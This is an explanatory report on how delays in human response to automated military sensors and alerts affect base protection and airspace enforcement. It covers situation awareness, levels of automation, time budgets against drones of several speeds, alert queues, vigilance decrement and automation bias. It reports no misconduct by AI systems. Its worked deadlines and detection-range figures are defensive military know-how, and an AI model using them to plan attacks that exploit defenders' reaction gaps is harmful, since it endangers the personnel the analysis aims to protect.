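# Delayed human intervention in automated military systems: effects on force protection and the enforcement of sovereignty

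## From automated alert to human action: the chain and its terms

Armed forces watch the air, sea and ground around them largely through automated systems. Radars, cameras and radio receivers detect objects, software tracks and sorts them, and autopilots hold ships and aircraft on course. In most of these systems, a person must check the output before anyone sounds an alarm, launches an interceptor or opens fire. If that person notices, understands or acts too slowly, the response comes late or not at all. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan. Stars and Stripes (2025), drawing on the Army's investigation, reported that an unknown object had appeared on the radar about four minutes before the strike and that nobody ordered the base to take cover.

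Delayed human intervention can affect two military tasks. Force protection means protecting personnel, bases, ships and equipment from harm. Sovereignty enforcement means detecting, identifying and responding to unauthorised entry into a state's airspace or waters. Much of the theory behind both tasks comes from civil aviation, where researchers have long studied how pilots and air traffic controllers work with automation.

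### One track through the chain

Suppose a small aircraft approaches a base at night. A radar sends out pulses, and its processor compares each returning echo with the background and keeps those above a threshold. The people on watch take no part in this step, called detection, but someone chose the threshold beforehand. A lower threshold misses fewer small drones but shows more birds on the screen.

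Software then joins successive echoes into a track, which is a moving object that the system follows. It predicts where the object should be on the next sweep, matches the new echo to that prediction, and from this calculates a speed and a heading. The operator sees the track as a symbol moving across a map, whether or not anyone knows what the object is.

Classification assigns the track a type (drone, bird, airliner) or a status (friendly, hostile, unknown). Software can compare speed, height and radar signature with stored examples, and can check for the coded reply that a friendly aircraft's transponder sends. A missing reply does not identify the track, because hostile drones, geese and allied aircraft with broken transponders all fail to reply. Some radars do not classify tracks, so the operator must do it by eye and experience.

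If the track meets a preset condition, such as "unknown and inside this radius", the system raises an alert, which is a signal that something may need a human response. The alert may be a loud tone or only a change of colour on a crowded screen.

People do most of the work from this point. Someone has to notice the alert, which can be hard for an operator with several screens and a radio. The next step is verification, which means checking the alert or classification against other evidence. The operator might turn a camera towards the track, ask a neighbouring unit what its radar shows, or look up whether a friendly flight is due. The equipment can help, for instance by pointing the camera automatically, but a person has to weigh the evidence.

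The next step is authorisation under the rules of engagement, the orders that fix when, and on whose authority, troops may use force. The operator at the console often lacks that authority and has to telephone someone who holds it, then describe a situation that person may not be able to see. The intervention itself begins only after this. It may be a warning, a takeover of manual control, an interception or a shot, and automation is often used again at this stage to steer a missile or aim a jammer.

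The steps need not happen in this order. A duty officer can send everyone to shelter while the operator is still turning the camera. The chain can also end without anyone firing a weapon. The 2026 handbook of the US military's counter-drone task force lists five tasks for defenders in sequence (detect, deny, disrupt, defeat and discipline) and treats shooting as a last resort, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*. Hiding what a drone was sent to photograph can defeat its purpose while it is still in the air.

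### Situation awareness, and how it fails in front of a correct display

The human steps in the chain depend on situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots and air traffic controllers, defined it in 1988 at three levels. *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) applied these levels to air traffic control. At level 1, perception, the controller knows which aircraft are present and their positions, speeds and headings. At level 2, comprehension, the controller knows what those facts mean for the task. At level 3, projection, the controller can anticipate what the aircraft will do next. For the operator at the base, perception is knowing that an object is to the south. Comprehension is realising that no friendly flight is due from there and that the object is heading for the sleeping quarters. Projection is seeing that it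 will arrive before the duty officer has finished a telephone call.

Perception, comprehension and projection can each fail even when every symbol on the screen is in the right place. Perception fails when the operator is looking at another screen, sees the symbol but forgets it under a heavy workload, or misreads it because they firmly expect something else. Comprehension fails when the operator sees the track but takes it for a bird. Endsley and Rodgers trace such errors to the person's mental model, their understanding of how things normally behave. The model may be incomplete or wrong for the case, or the person may rely too heavily on its default assumptions, such as that aircraft from that direction at that hour are always friendly. A common error in projection is to assume that the present trend will continue unchanged. An operator who correctly believes that a drone is hostile may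 still assume that it will keep circling, and so misjudge how much time is left.

Endsley and Rodgers also give figures from earlier work on how often each level fails. Of major airline accidents associated with pilot error, 88% involved a problem with situation awareness. Of those problems, 72% were failures of perception, 22% of comprehension and 6% of projection. In 33 incidents involving air traffic controllers, the shares were 69%, 19% and 12%. The necessary data were unavailable in only 18% of the controllers' perception failures. In just over half, the controllers failed to monitor or observe the data, most often because another task distracted them. The controllers' incidents came from voluntary reports, which Endsley and Rodgers warn are not a representative sample, and none of these figures concerns base defence. Still, they give a reason to doubt that better sensors alone would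 cure slow responses.

Awareness is also distinct from action. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), which adapts Endsley's model for equipment trials, describes a loop in which awareness leads to a decision, the decision leads to an action, and the action changes the situation, which the person must then perceive again. A person can understand the situation fully and still lose time at the decision because they lack permission or confidence.

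### Degrees of automation

What the person has to do depends on how much of the chain the machine performs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions that designers can automate into four: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can be automated to a different extent. The paper also argues that automation changes human activity and does not merely remove some of it, a point that recurs in nearly all later research. An operator whose radar tracks objects automatically no longer plots them by hand but must now supervise the tracker, a job that demands different skills and fails in different ways.

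The effect of an operator's delay depends on which of three kinds of automation is in use. The first only gathers and displays information, as a surveillance radar does. The second recommends a course of action, such as a ranked list of threats with a weapon proposed for each, and waits for approval. With either of these, nothing happens until the operator acts, so hesitating for a few seconds can leave a base undefended. The third kind acts unless a person stops it, so the same hesitation lets the machine's choice go ahead unchecked and can destroy a friendly aircraft.

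The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains the related terms used in US policy. With a human "in the loop", a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets while an operator monitors it and can halt an engagement. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. These categories come from a Department of Defense directive, reissued in 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive's earlier text allowed on-the-loop weapons for local defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one, but did not allow them to select humans as targets. Just Security pointed out in July 2026 that writers often mix up the terms.

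The categories depend on who selects and engages the target, so they leave out much of the chain. A soldier who decides every shot is fully in the loop, but may know only what software selected for display about the target and how it labelled the track. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues on similar grounds that the official definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. A revision of targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes a development from humans initiating actions towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told the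 same reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

How much protection that human provides is disputed. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that having a person oversee a machine does not by itself reduce the risk, because people over-rely on automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. She also describes a case in which the person should not intervene. Pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18 fighter monitor a catapult launch with their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more reliably than they can and manual correction makes a crash more likely. A late or absent intervention is therefore a fault only where a prompt one would have helped.

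### Who needs a warning and who may act

Force protection and sovereignty enforcement both require someone to warn those in danger and someone with authority to decide what to do about the intruder. The two jobs need different amounts of evidence. Suspicion is enough to justify an order to take shelter, since a false alarm means lost sleep and, if it happens often, some loss of trust. Firing requires stronger evidence because a mistake may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. A base that cannot shoot anything down can still save lives if it warns its people quickly enough. An Army soldier told The Intercept (2024) that small outposts in Jordan, Syria and Iraq depended on outside warnings over a secure telephone, and that troops sometimes passed them on by knocking on doors.

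In sovereignty enforcement, the people who need a warning may be civil air traffic controllers, coastguards or the residents of a border town, and the authority to act may lie with a national air-defence commander or a minister. The state usually responds to an intrusion without using force, for example by radioing the aircraft, intercepting it to identify it, or escorting it back to the border. If the state identifies the intruder only after it has left, it can still protest but can no longer turn the aircraft back or bring it down.

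At a base on home soil, force protection and the enforcement of sovereignty overlap, because a drone over the runway both endangers the people below and violates national airspace. It can then be very hard to determine who may act. Section 130i of title 10 of the US Code lets the military use counter-drone equipment to protect "covered" sites at home, but a site qualifies only if it relates to one of nine missions, including nuclear deterrence, missile defence and the air defence of the United States. Inspectors visited ten sites where drones had intruded and found more than 20 policy documents on the subject, some of which contradicted one another, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). Navy officials told the inspectors that the guards at one shipbuilding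 office were contractors, who had no authority to operate the equipment even if a site had covered status.

### When automation is the cause of a delay

A delay is automation-induced when the system had usable information but its design, or the human role it created, slowed the response. One way to test for this is to ask whether a different display, alert or division of work would have produced a faster response with the same sensor data, rules and weapons. If so, the automation or the role it created accounts for at least part of the delay.

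Information can be usable without being conclusive, and it can be usable for one intervention but not another. An unlabelled track closing on a base is enough to justify a camera check or a call to take cover, but not a missile. The test also does not establish whether the automation did more good than harm. The watch at a base may waste some of the warning time a radar provides, but without the radar it would have had none.

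Four other causes produce delays that look much the same from outside.

In some cases, the sensor may register nothing. When unidentified drones appeared over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia in December 2023, the Defense Department had little ability to detect, track, disrupt, or defeat them, according to Lopez in *DOD Better Now at Defending Domestically Against Unmanned Systems*. More attentive operators would not have made up for that.

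The rules may have forbidden action. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that a large share of US installations had no operational approval to use counter-drone equipment. Under a 2020 policy, officials had to buy the equipment and test it in an operational setting before they could apply for approval. Installations without approval still have the right to defend themselves against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, but a drone that hovers and films may show neither. Washington has since loosened some of these constraints. In January, DefenseScoop (2026) reported new authority for senior service leaders to designate covered sites. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 28 September that told officials who review counter-drone requests to treat delay as an operational risk.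 The memorandum leaves the rules for using the equipment unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. These measures address delays of weeks and months in getting equipment approved, but they do little for an operator with an unknown track on the screen.

Acting sooner may have been unsafe. Jamming can disrupt the navigation of civil aircraft, and when a missile brings down a drone over a town, the wreckage falls on the town. An operator who waits for an airliner to clear the line of fire is making proper use of the time.

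A crew may detect and verify a target and obtain permission within seconds, but have no available weapon that can reach it. The crew can then only give a warning, and the fair measure of its response is how quickly it gives one.

Real cases mix these causes. A commander who hesitates because hostile intent is unclear faces a legal limit, but the intent may be unclear only because slow verification has not yet identified the track. The apparent cause can also change as evidence comes in. An early official assessment of the Tower 22 attack, relayed at the time by the Daily Caller News Foundation, held that the drone had flown too low for the base's sensors, which would have made the cause simply a failure of detection. The later investigation found that the unknown object had appeared on radar. It also found that higher headquarters had refused the base both a better radar and an air-defence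 system, so this one incident raises questions about attention, equipment and weapons. The base's radars did not classify drones, which was both a gap in what the equipment could measure and a design that left the hardest judgement in the chain to a tired night crew.

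## How lost seconds become operational risk: the time budget

Whether a slow response does harm depends on the time budget, the time between first detection and the last moment an intervention can still work. Four minutes, roughly what the watch at Tower 22 had, can be enough to get people under cover but not to launch a fighter aircraft.

### The formula

For an object flying straight towards a base at constant speed, the budget is a simple division:

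time available = (detection distance − last useful distance) ÷ speed

The last useful distance is how far away the object may be, at the closest, when the intervention takes effect. If the defenders want a drone to crash outside the fence, it might be two kilometres. For a warning it is zero, because people only need to be under cover by the moment of impact. Against this stands the time the response takes:

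time required = noticing + verifying + authorising + acting

Acting includes whatever follows the decision, such as the run to a shelter or the flight of a missile. An analyst can count that time as part of acting or convert it into distance and add it to the last useful distance, but not both.

Both quantities vary from one night to the next, so the comparison gives a probability:

risk = probability that time required exceeds time available × harm that timely action would have prevented

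The second factor is usually smaller than the total harm. If a drone injures 15 people and shelter would have spared ten of them, a late warning accounts for only those ten injuries. The formula also implies a stricter deadline than often exists. A warning ten seconds late still helps people standing next to a bunker, although a missile launched ten seconds late may achieve nothing.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same comparison to estimate how often a nuclear plant's crew will fail at a task in an emergency. Its method separates lack of time from error. Pt is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, and Pc is the probability that the crew gets the task wrong even with enough time. At a military base, mistaking a hostile drone for a friendly one would be an error of the second kind. The overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).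 With Pt at 19% and Pc at 10%, the crew fails 27% of the time, and extra warning could not reduce that below 10%. The NRC also treats coordination between teams as a separate task that can fail, which earlier methods did not do explicitly. At a base, that would include the call for authorisation.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a radar detects a drone 12 km from a base, approaching at 50 metres per second, so the drone will arrive in 240 seconds. Broadcasting the order to take cover takes 20 seconds and reaching shelter takes 60. That leaves 160 seconds for someone to notice the track, check it and decide to give the order. By then the drone is 4 km away.

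Suppose that noticing and checking take a median of 80 seconds and that the times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution has a long tail of slow cases and no negative times. If sigma, the parameter that sets the spread, is 0.8, about two thirds of the times fall between 36 and 178 seconds.

The limit of 160 seconds is twice the median. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, and dividing it by 0.8 puts the limit 0.87 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. About 19% of the curve lies beyond that point, so about one warning in five comes too late. If a second task for the operator or a poor display doubles the median to 160 seconds, half of the warnings come too late.

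The mean does not show this. In the first case it is 110 seconds, which is 50 seconds inside the limit, so an exercise report that gave only the mean would make the base look safe. A steadier crew with a median of 110 seconds and a sigma of 0.2 has almost the same mean, 112 seconds, but gives only 3% of its warnings too late. Fast nights do not make up for slow ones, because finishing a check two minutes early brings no benefit and finishing it two minutes late can get people killed. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles, Baweja and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about nuclear plants, where analysts have typically used a single figure for the time a task takes. According to the paper, such figures can mask the risk that comes from differences among crews and conditions.

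The best comparison for the example's sigma of 0.8 comes from simulated emergencies in nuclear control rooms. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reports that lognormal distributions generally fit operators' times better than other distributions. The slowest twentieth of responses took at least two to six times the median, with the widest spread in short tasks. That corresponds to a sigma of about 0.42 to 1.09, which would make 5% to 26% of warnings late in the example. *InSight-R* (2025), a study of nuclear control-room interfaces, used a much narrower sigma of 0.28, which would make fewer than 1% late. None of these data come from air-defence crews, and Chang notes that there are few data even for nuclear tasks outside the main control room. The 19% therefore illustrates the method and is not an estimate for any real base.

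The example also assumes that the time available is fixed. In practice, a small drone flying low among hills may both appear late on the radar and be hard to identify. Long checks then tend to coincide with short time budgets, so the true share of late warnings is higher than a calculation that treats the two as independent would suggest.

### The budget with published speeds and ranges

Fifty metres per second is 180 km/h, the approximate speed that CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136* gives for the propeller-driven attack drones that Iran designed and Russia builds as the Geran-1 and Geran-2. The 12 km matches a range setting on the IRIS radar. After trials in Ukraine, its Dutch manufacturer, Robin Radar (2025), announced a software update that lets users switch the range from 5 km to 12 km. These are instrumented ranges, the distances out to which the radar processes echoes, and the radar may not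 detect a particular drone until it is closer. The company's commercial chief put the ideal distance for seeing a Shahed at 7 to 8 km, according to DefenseMirror's *Ukraine Hopes to Stop Russian ‘Shahed’ Kamikaze Drones with Upgraded Iris Radar* (2025). Makers' figures for other equipment range from up to 1 km for the radar in one Dedrone kit to between 5 and 20 km, depending on the size of the drone, for Anduril's Lattice system, according to *Advance and Refinement*, a 2024 review of drone detection.

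If the radar in the example first sees the drone at 8 km, the drone arrives in 160 seconds, and the crew has only 80 seconds for noticing and checking. Working at the same pace, the crew is then late half the time.

Drone speed has changed more than range. Hindustan Times' *Russia’s new jet-powered drones mark latest evolution in air war above Ukraine* reports that Russia introduced the jet-powered Geran-3 (330 km/h) in 2025 and the Geran-4 (500 km/h) later that year, and first used the Geran-5 (about 600 km/h) operationally in August 2026. Ukrainian military intelligence lists the Geran-5's cruising speed as 450 to 600 km/h (ArmyInform, *Intelligence reveals characteristics and component base of Russia’s new Geran-5 UAV*, 2026). In November, a Ukrainian lawmaker said that Russia was testing a Geran-6 capable of 1,000 km/h (NV, *Russia tests Geran-6 attack drone capable of 1,000 km/h, Ukrainian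 lawmaker warns*, 2026). The table gives the seconds from detection to impact at these speeds.

| Drone | Speed | Detected at 12 km | Detected at 8 km | Detected at 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 | 180 km/h | 240 s | 160 s | 100 s |
| Geran-3 | 330 km/h | 131 s | 87 s | 55 s |
| Geran-4 | 500 km/h | 86 s | 58 s | 36 s |
| Geran-5 | 600 km/h | 72 s | 48 s | 30 s |
| Geran-6 (in testing) | 1,000 km/h | 43 s | 29 s | 18 s |

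Broadcasting the order and reaching shelter still take 80 seconds. Against a Geran-3 detected at 12 km, the watch has 51 seconds left, and the crew in the example would be late 71% of the time. Against a Geran-4, it has six seconds. Against a Geran-5, people would still be running when the drone struck, even if the order went out the instant the drone was detected.

Drones do not always fly at these top speeds. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told NDTV's *600 Km Per Hour Drones Launched In Waves* that the Geran-4 cruises at 300 to 400 km/h and reaches 500 km/h only in dashes. At 350 km/h it would need about two minutes to cover the 12 km, which leaves 43 seconds for the watch.

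Defenders may also see jet drones sooner. A Ukrainian air-defence colonel said the Geran-3 is easier to detect on radar than its predecessor, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new drone outruns old Shahed by four times*. This probably recovers only part of the lost time. Other things being equal, a radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of the target's echo strength. To give defenders the same 240 seconds as a Shahed, a Geran-3 would have to be detected at 22 km, which requires an echo about 11 times as strong as the Shahed's. A Geran-5 would have to be detected at 40 km, which requires an echo more than 120 times as strong.

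### Different interventions, different deadlines

The same track creates several deadlines at once. The order to take cover must go out a fixed number of seconds before the drone arrives, because people run to shelter at the same pace whatever is coming. A drone flying at 180 km/h must therefore be at least 4 km away when the order is given, and one flying at 500 km/h must be at least 11 km away.

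The deadline for shooting depends on how fast the defenders' weapon flies. If an interceptor meets a drone head-on and must hit it at least a distance R from the base, the drone must be at least R × (1 + drone speed ÷ interceptor speed) away at launch. Bondar, quoted by NDTV, puts the top speed of Ukraine's interceptor drones at about 250 to 300 km/h. With an interceptor speed of 288 km/h (80 metres per second) and an R of 2 km, the defenders must launch before a Shahed comes within 3.25 km, which leaves 175 seconds to notice, verify and authorise. Against a Geran-4 at full speed, they must launch before it comes within about 5.5 km, which leaves 47 seconds.

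The deadlines for warning and shooting are 15 seconds apart for the Shahed and about 40 seconds apart for the Geran-4. For the Geran-4, the warning deadline comes first. A crew that delays the warning until it is sure enough to shoot may still hit the drone, but if it misses, everyone will be in the open.

These figures are optimistic for the defence because they assume a perfect head-on approach and an instant launch. Interceptors that chase from behind cannot catch a faster target. In Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026), an engineer at a defence contractor says the goal is now to meet the Geran-5 from the front, which he calls much harder.

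Missiles let defenders reach farther, but each second of delay loses them more distance. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* works through a case in which a radar detects an incoming missile at about 56 km and the defenders take ten seconds to launch an interceptor that flies at the speed of sound. If the incoming missile flies at the same speed, it covers 3.4 km before the launch, and the two meet 26 km out. At three times the speed of sound it covers 10.3 km, and by the same arithmetic they would meet only about 11 km out, so the defenders would lose most of their room for a second shot.

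Combat reports are consistent with this arithmetic in direction, but they do not separate human delay from other causes of missed interceptions. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026), Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, said that a delay of "several dozen seconds" may rule out intercepting a target flying at 500 to 700 km/h. At 600 km/h, a target flies 5 km in thirty seconds. In September the spokesman of Ukraine's air force put the interception rate at about 60% for the Geran-5 and 95% for other drones, Hindustan Times reported. Much of that gap would remain even if every crew reacted instantly, because the Geran-5 outruns most interceptor drones and flies above the reach of machine guns. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Euromaidan Press that a jet drone is no different from any other target for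 conventional air-defence missiles.

Interception by aircraft takes minutes. According to NATO (2021), an alert pilot is airborne within about 15 minutes of the alarm. In that time, a drone at 185 km/h travels 46 km and one at 600 km/h travels 150 km, so a radar with a 12 km range detects them too late to help in deciding whether to launch a fighter. When the purpose is to enforce sovereignty, the fighters may have to arrive before the intruder leaves. A drone that crosses 40 km of a country's territory at 185 km/h is gone in 13 minutes, possibly before the fighters have taken off. Air forces save time by launching before they have identified the threat. Forces News' *Primed and ready to protect NATO airspace* reports that pilots are often in the air before they are told what the threat is.

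Which deadline applies therefore depends on the equipment available. As of summer 2026, NATO countries had used fighters for all their recent drone shootdowns, partly because the cheaper ground systems they had ordered were not yet in service, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026). An interceptor drone already at the border would leave more of the time budget for verification.

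Collision avoidance has the shortest deadlines in the air, because both aircraft may be moving and the time available depends on their closing speed. *Demonstrating ViSafe* describes a 2025 camera-based collision-avoidance system for drones that can reliably detect a six-rotor drone at 287 m and a larger winged drone at 525 m. In head-on tests, the six-rotor drone left at most 14.4 seconds to react and the winged drone 13.1, because the winged drone was visible from nearly twice as far but the distance closed twice as fast. The manoeuvre takes up part of that time, leaving very little for a person who must first notice the alert and take over the controls. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, a 2026 paper, adds up the delays in detection, decision and evasion and uses the closing speed to calculate a critical distance, inside which avoidance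 comes too late. It also requires safe separation throughout the encounter, not just when the paths cross.

### When alerts queue

The time budget so far covers one track and one operator with nothing else to do. If several alerts arrive, each may have to wait for the ones before it.

An operator whose checks average 90 seconds can complete at most 40 an hour. At 30 alerts an hour, the operator is busy three quarters of the time. In the standard single-server model of queueing theory, the average time in hours from an alert's arrival to the end of its check is 1 ÷ (checks possible per hour − alerts per hour). That is 3 minutes at 20 alerts an hour, 6 minutes at 30 and 15 minutes at 36. At 40, the queue grows without limit. The delay rises so steeply because alerts come at irregular intervals, and an operator cannot use the idle minutes of a quiet spell to check alerts that arrive together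 later.

In the model, with the 160-second deadline from the earlier example, an operator who almost never has a queue finishes 17% of checks too late. The share rises to 41% at 20 alerts an hour and 64% at 30. The operator works at the same speed in all three cases, so the increase comes from alerts waiting in the queue. False alarms add to this wait, since spending 90 seconds ruling out a flock of geese delays the next check as much as spending 90 seconds on a real drone.

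These results depend on the assumptions that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one operator checks them in order of arrival, and that checking times follow an exponential distribution, in which very short times are the most common. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, a 2021 paper on remote supervisors for driverless cars, acknowledges that exponential checking times are unrealistic because a task rarely takes no time at all. The error is small here, since lognormal checks with the same average length and a sigma of 0.8 give a delay of 5.8 minutes instead of 6 at 30 alerts an hour.

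Bursts of alerts undermine the model more. If ten tracks appear together, the operator finishes the last check 15 minutes later on average, even though ten alerts an hour is only a quarter of what the operator can handle. Within the 160 seconds, the operator would finish fewer than two checks. How much this matters depends on the intervention. If all ten tracks are attack drones, confirming the first is enough to sound a siren that protects everyone, but each shot needs its own check. If nine are birds and one is a drone, the siren may have to wait until the operator reaches the drone.

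Taking the most urgent alert first can help if something marks it as urgent before anyone has checked it. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, a 2018 study, examines one operator supervising several robot boats whose requests carry different probabilities of failure. Each boat decides whether to join the queue or carry on without help. Staying out shortens the queue for the others, but if the boat then fails, the operator has to spend longer fixing the problem.

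Adding a second, equally fast operator to a shared queue of 30 alerts an hour cuts the average delay from 6 minutes to about 1 minute 45 seconds. The gain disappears if both operators must examine every alert, or if both wait for the same officer's permission. Some alerts need a supervisor immediately, as with the merging cars in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*. For these, the useful measure is the chance that every operator is busy, which at 20 such alerts an hour is one in three with one operator and about 8% with two.

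The weakest assumption is that the operator always works at the same speed. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component*, a 2019 survey, notes that operators' efficiency changes with arousal and fatigue, and so with how busy they have recently been. In the model used by *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, a 2013 paper, operators take longer to perceive and respond both when they are overloaded and when they have had almost nothing to do. The proposed remedy for overload is a short rest after a task whenever the operator's workload has passed a threshold. This does not help a guard on a quiet night, who may not have had a real alert for months.

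## Why people supervising automation respond slowly

Psychologists were first drawn to this problem during the Second World War, when radar operators on British anti-submarine patrols missed targets that were visible on their screens. The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a person could keep watch reliably. The guard on a quiet night has much the same job as those operators. Later researchers found other causes of late responses, several of which affect busy operators as much as bored ones.

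### Vigilance on a long watch

Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, simulated radar watching with a plain dial and a single pointer. The pointer moved one small step each second but jumped two steps at irregular intervals. Servicemen watched it alone for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. Each half-hour contained 12 double jumps among 1,800 movements. In the results Mackworth published in 1948, the men missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the other three. This fall in detection is called the vigilance decrement, and most of it happened early in the watch.

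Psychologists explain the decline in vigilance in two ways. Sustained attention is tiring, so the watcher becomes less able to tell a signal from the background. The watcher also learns how rare signals are and starts to require stronger evidence before reporting one. A guard who has seen hundreds of geese on the radar may see a new track clearly and still wait for another sweep before calling anyone. Rest reduces tiredness but does not change the guard's expectation that signals are rare.

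Mackworth's percentages do not apply directly to a radar watch. A double jump was over in a second, whereas a track stays on the screen for minutes, so the operator has several chances to see it. But his men had 24 signals an hour, far more than most bases get, and people generally detect signals less well when they are rarer. The decrement also matters less if the system sounds a loud tone than if the only sign of a new track is a small symbol or a change of colour.

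### Complacency when automation is consistent

Complacency arises when a person is supposed to check a machine that is already doing the monitoring. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this with 24 non-pilots, who each spent two hours in total on a simplified flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred, balanced the fuel in several tanks, and supervised an automated system that detected and corrected faults on the engine gauges. When the system occasionally left a fault uncorrected, the participant had to notice and press a key.

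For half of the participants, the system corrected a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or 56%. For the others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability detected 33% of the system's failures, and those with changing reliability detected 82%. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected nearly all the failures. The neglect therefore depended on having other tasks. Participants attended to the joystick and the fuel, which visibly needed attention, instead of the gauges, which the system seemed to be handling.

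Researchers disagree about whether to blame the operator for this. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator is complacent only if they check the automation less often than they should, given how often it fails and how much else they have to do. An operator who divides their attention as well as anyone could will still discover some failures late. If that is right, some of the delay at a busy console comes from how the job is designed, and urging the operator to be more careful would not remove it.

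Some experiments record complacency as a slow reaction and others as a missed failure. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey pointed out that under time pressure a very late reaction amounts to a miss. Conversely, many laboratory misses are reactions that would have come after the experimenter stopped counting, and an operator may still have time for such a reaction when a track stays on the screen.

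Miss rates translate into delays. Suppose a watchkeeper looks at the radar every 30 seconds, and a new track appears at a random moment between looks. If each look has an 82% chance of catching the track, the watchkeeper takes about 22 seconds on average to notice it. If the chance is 33%, the average is 76 seconds, and in about one case in seven the watchkeeper still has not noticed the track after 150 seconds. In the earlier example of a slow drone detected at 12 km, the watch had 160 seconds to notice the track, check it and decide. These delays are only illustrative, because the two detection rates come from people watching engine gauges. Real delays at the same detection rates would probably be longer, because someone who has dismissed a symbol once is likely to dismiss it again.

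### Out of the loop

A person who notices that an automated system has failed must then take over its task, and the out-of-the-loop problem is that they are badly prepared to do so. Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe this problem in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. With little to do during normal operation, the operator gradually loses track of the system's state. When the system fails, they may not know which correction it needs, and they may have lost the manual skill to make it.

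An experiment published in 1995 tested the first part of this explanation. Participants solved navigation problems with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions from stored rules, under five degrees of control that ranged from working unaided to letting the system decide everything. When the system failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than people who had been working unaided. Questions about their situation awareness showed that they were slower because they understood less of what the facts meant (comprehension), although they knew the basic facts about as well as the others (perception). The loss of comprehension was smaller when people had kept some part in the decision.

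Kaber and Endsley then asked which parts of a task a person should keep. Thirty university students watched boxes of different sizes and colours move towards the centre of a screen and had to eliminate them before they arrived. The experiment used ten levels of automation, which divided four functions between student and computer: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. In some trials the automation cut out three times, for a minute each, and the student had to work manually. In others the screen froze so that the experimenters could ask the student what was happening.

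*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. They did worse when the computer also helped to generate options, perhaps because weighing its suggestions took time. Having the computer carry out the task instead of people improved performance in normal conditions but slowed people's recovery when the automation failed.

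Students eliminating boxes differ greatly from a weapons crew, but a small experiment with professionals suggests a similar effect. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested 12 professional pilots on a simulated targeting task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. Both automated conditions also produced less tracking error than manual control. The paper recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot for performance reasons, separate from the legal and ethical arguments for doing so.

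### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias refers to errors people make because they rely on an automated output instead of checking for themselves. These include omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the automation gave no alert, and commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong alert or recommendation.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to report, and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. They gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always correct. Half the students also had an automated aid that alerted them to events and recommended actions, and the experimenters told them it was not perfectly reliable. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same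 events without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

The omission errors matter more for late responses. The gauges showed everything the students needed, but an extra source of warnings made them slower to use it. At a base, an operator whose system usually sounds a tone for hostile drones may pay less attention to tracks that appear without one. The operator may then take the silence as evidence that such a track is harmless, although the classifier may simply not recognise a new model of drone.

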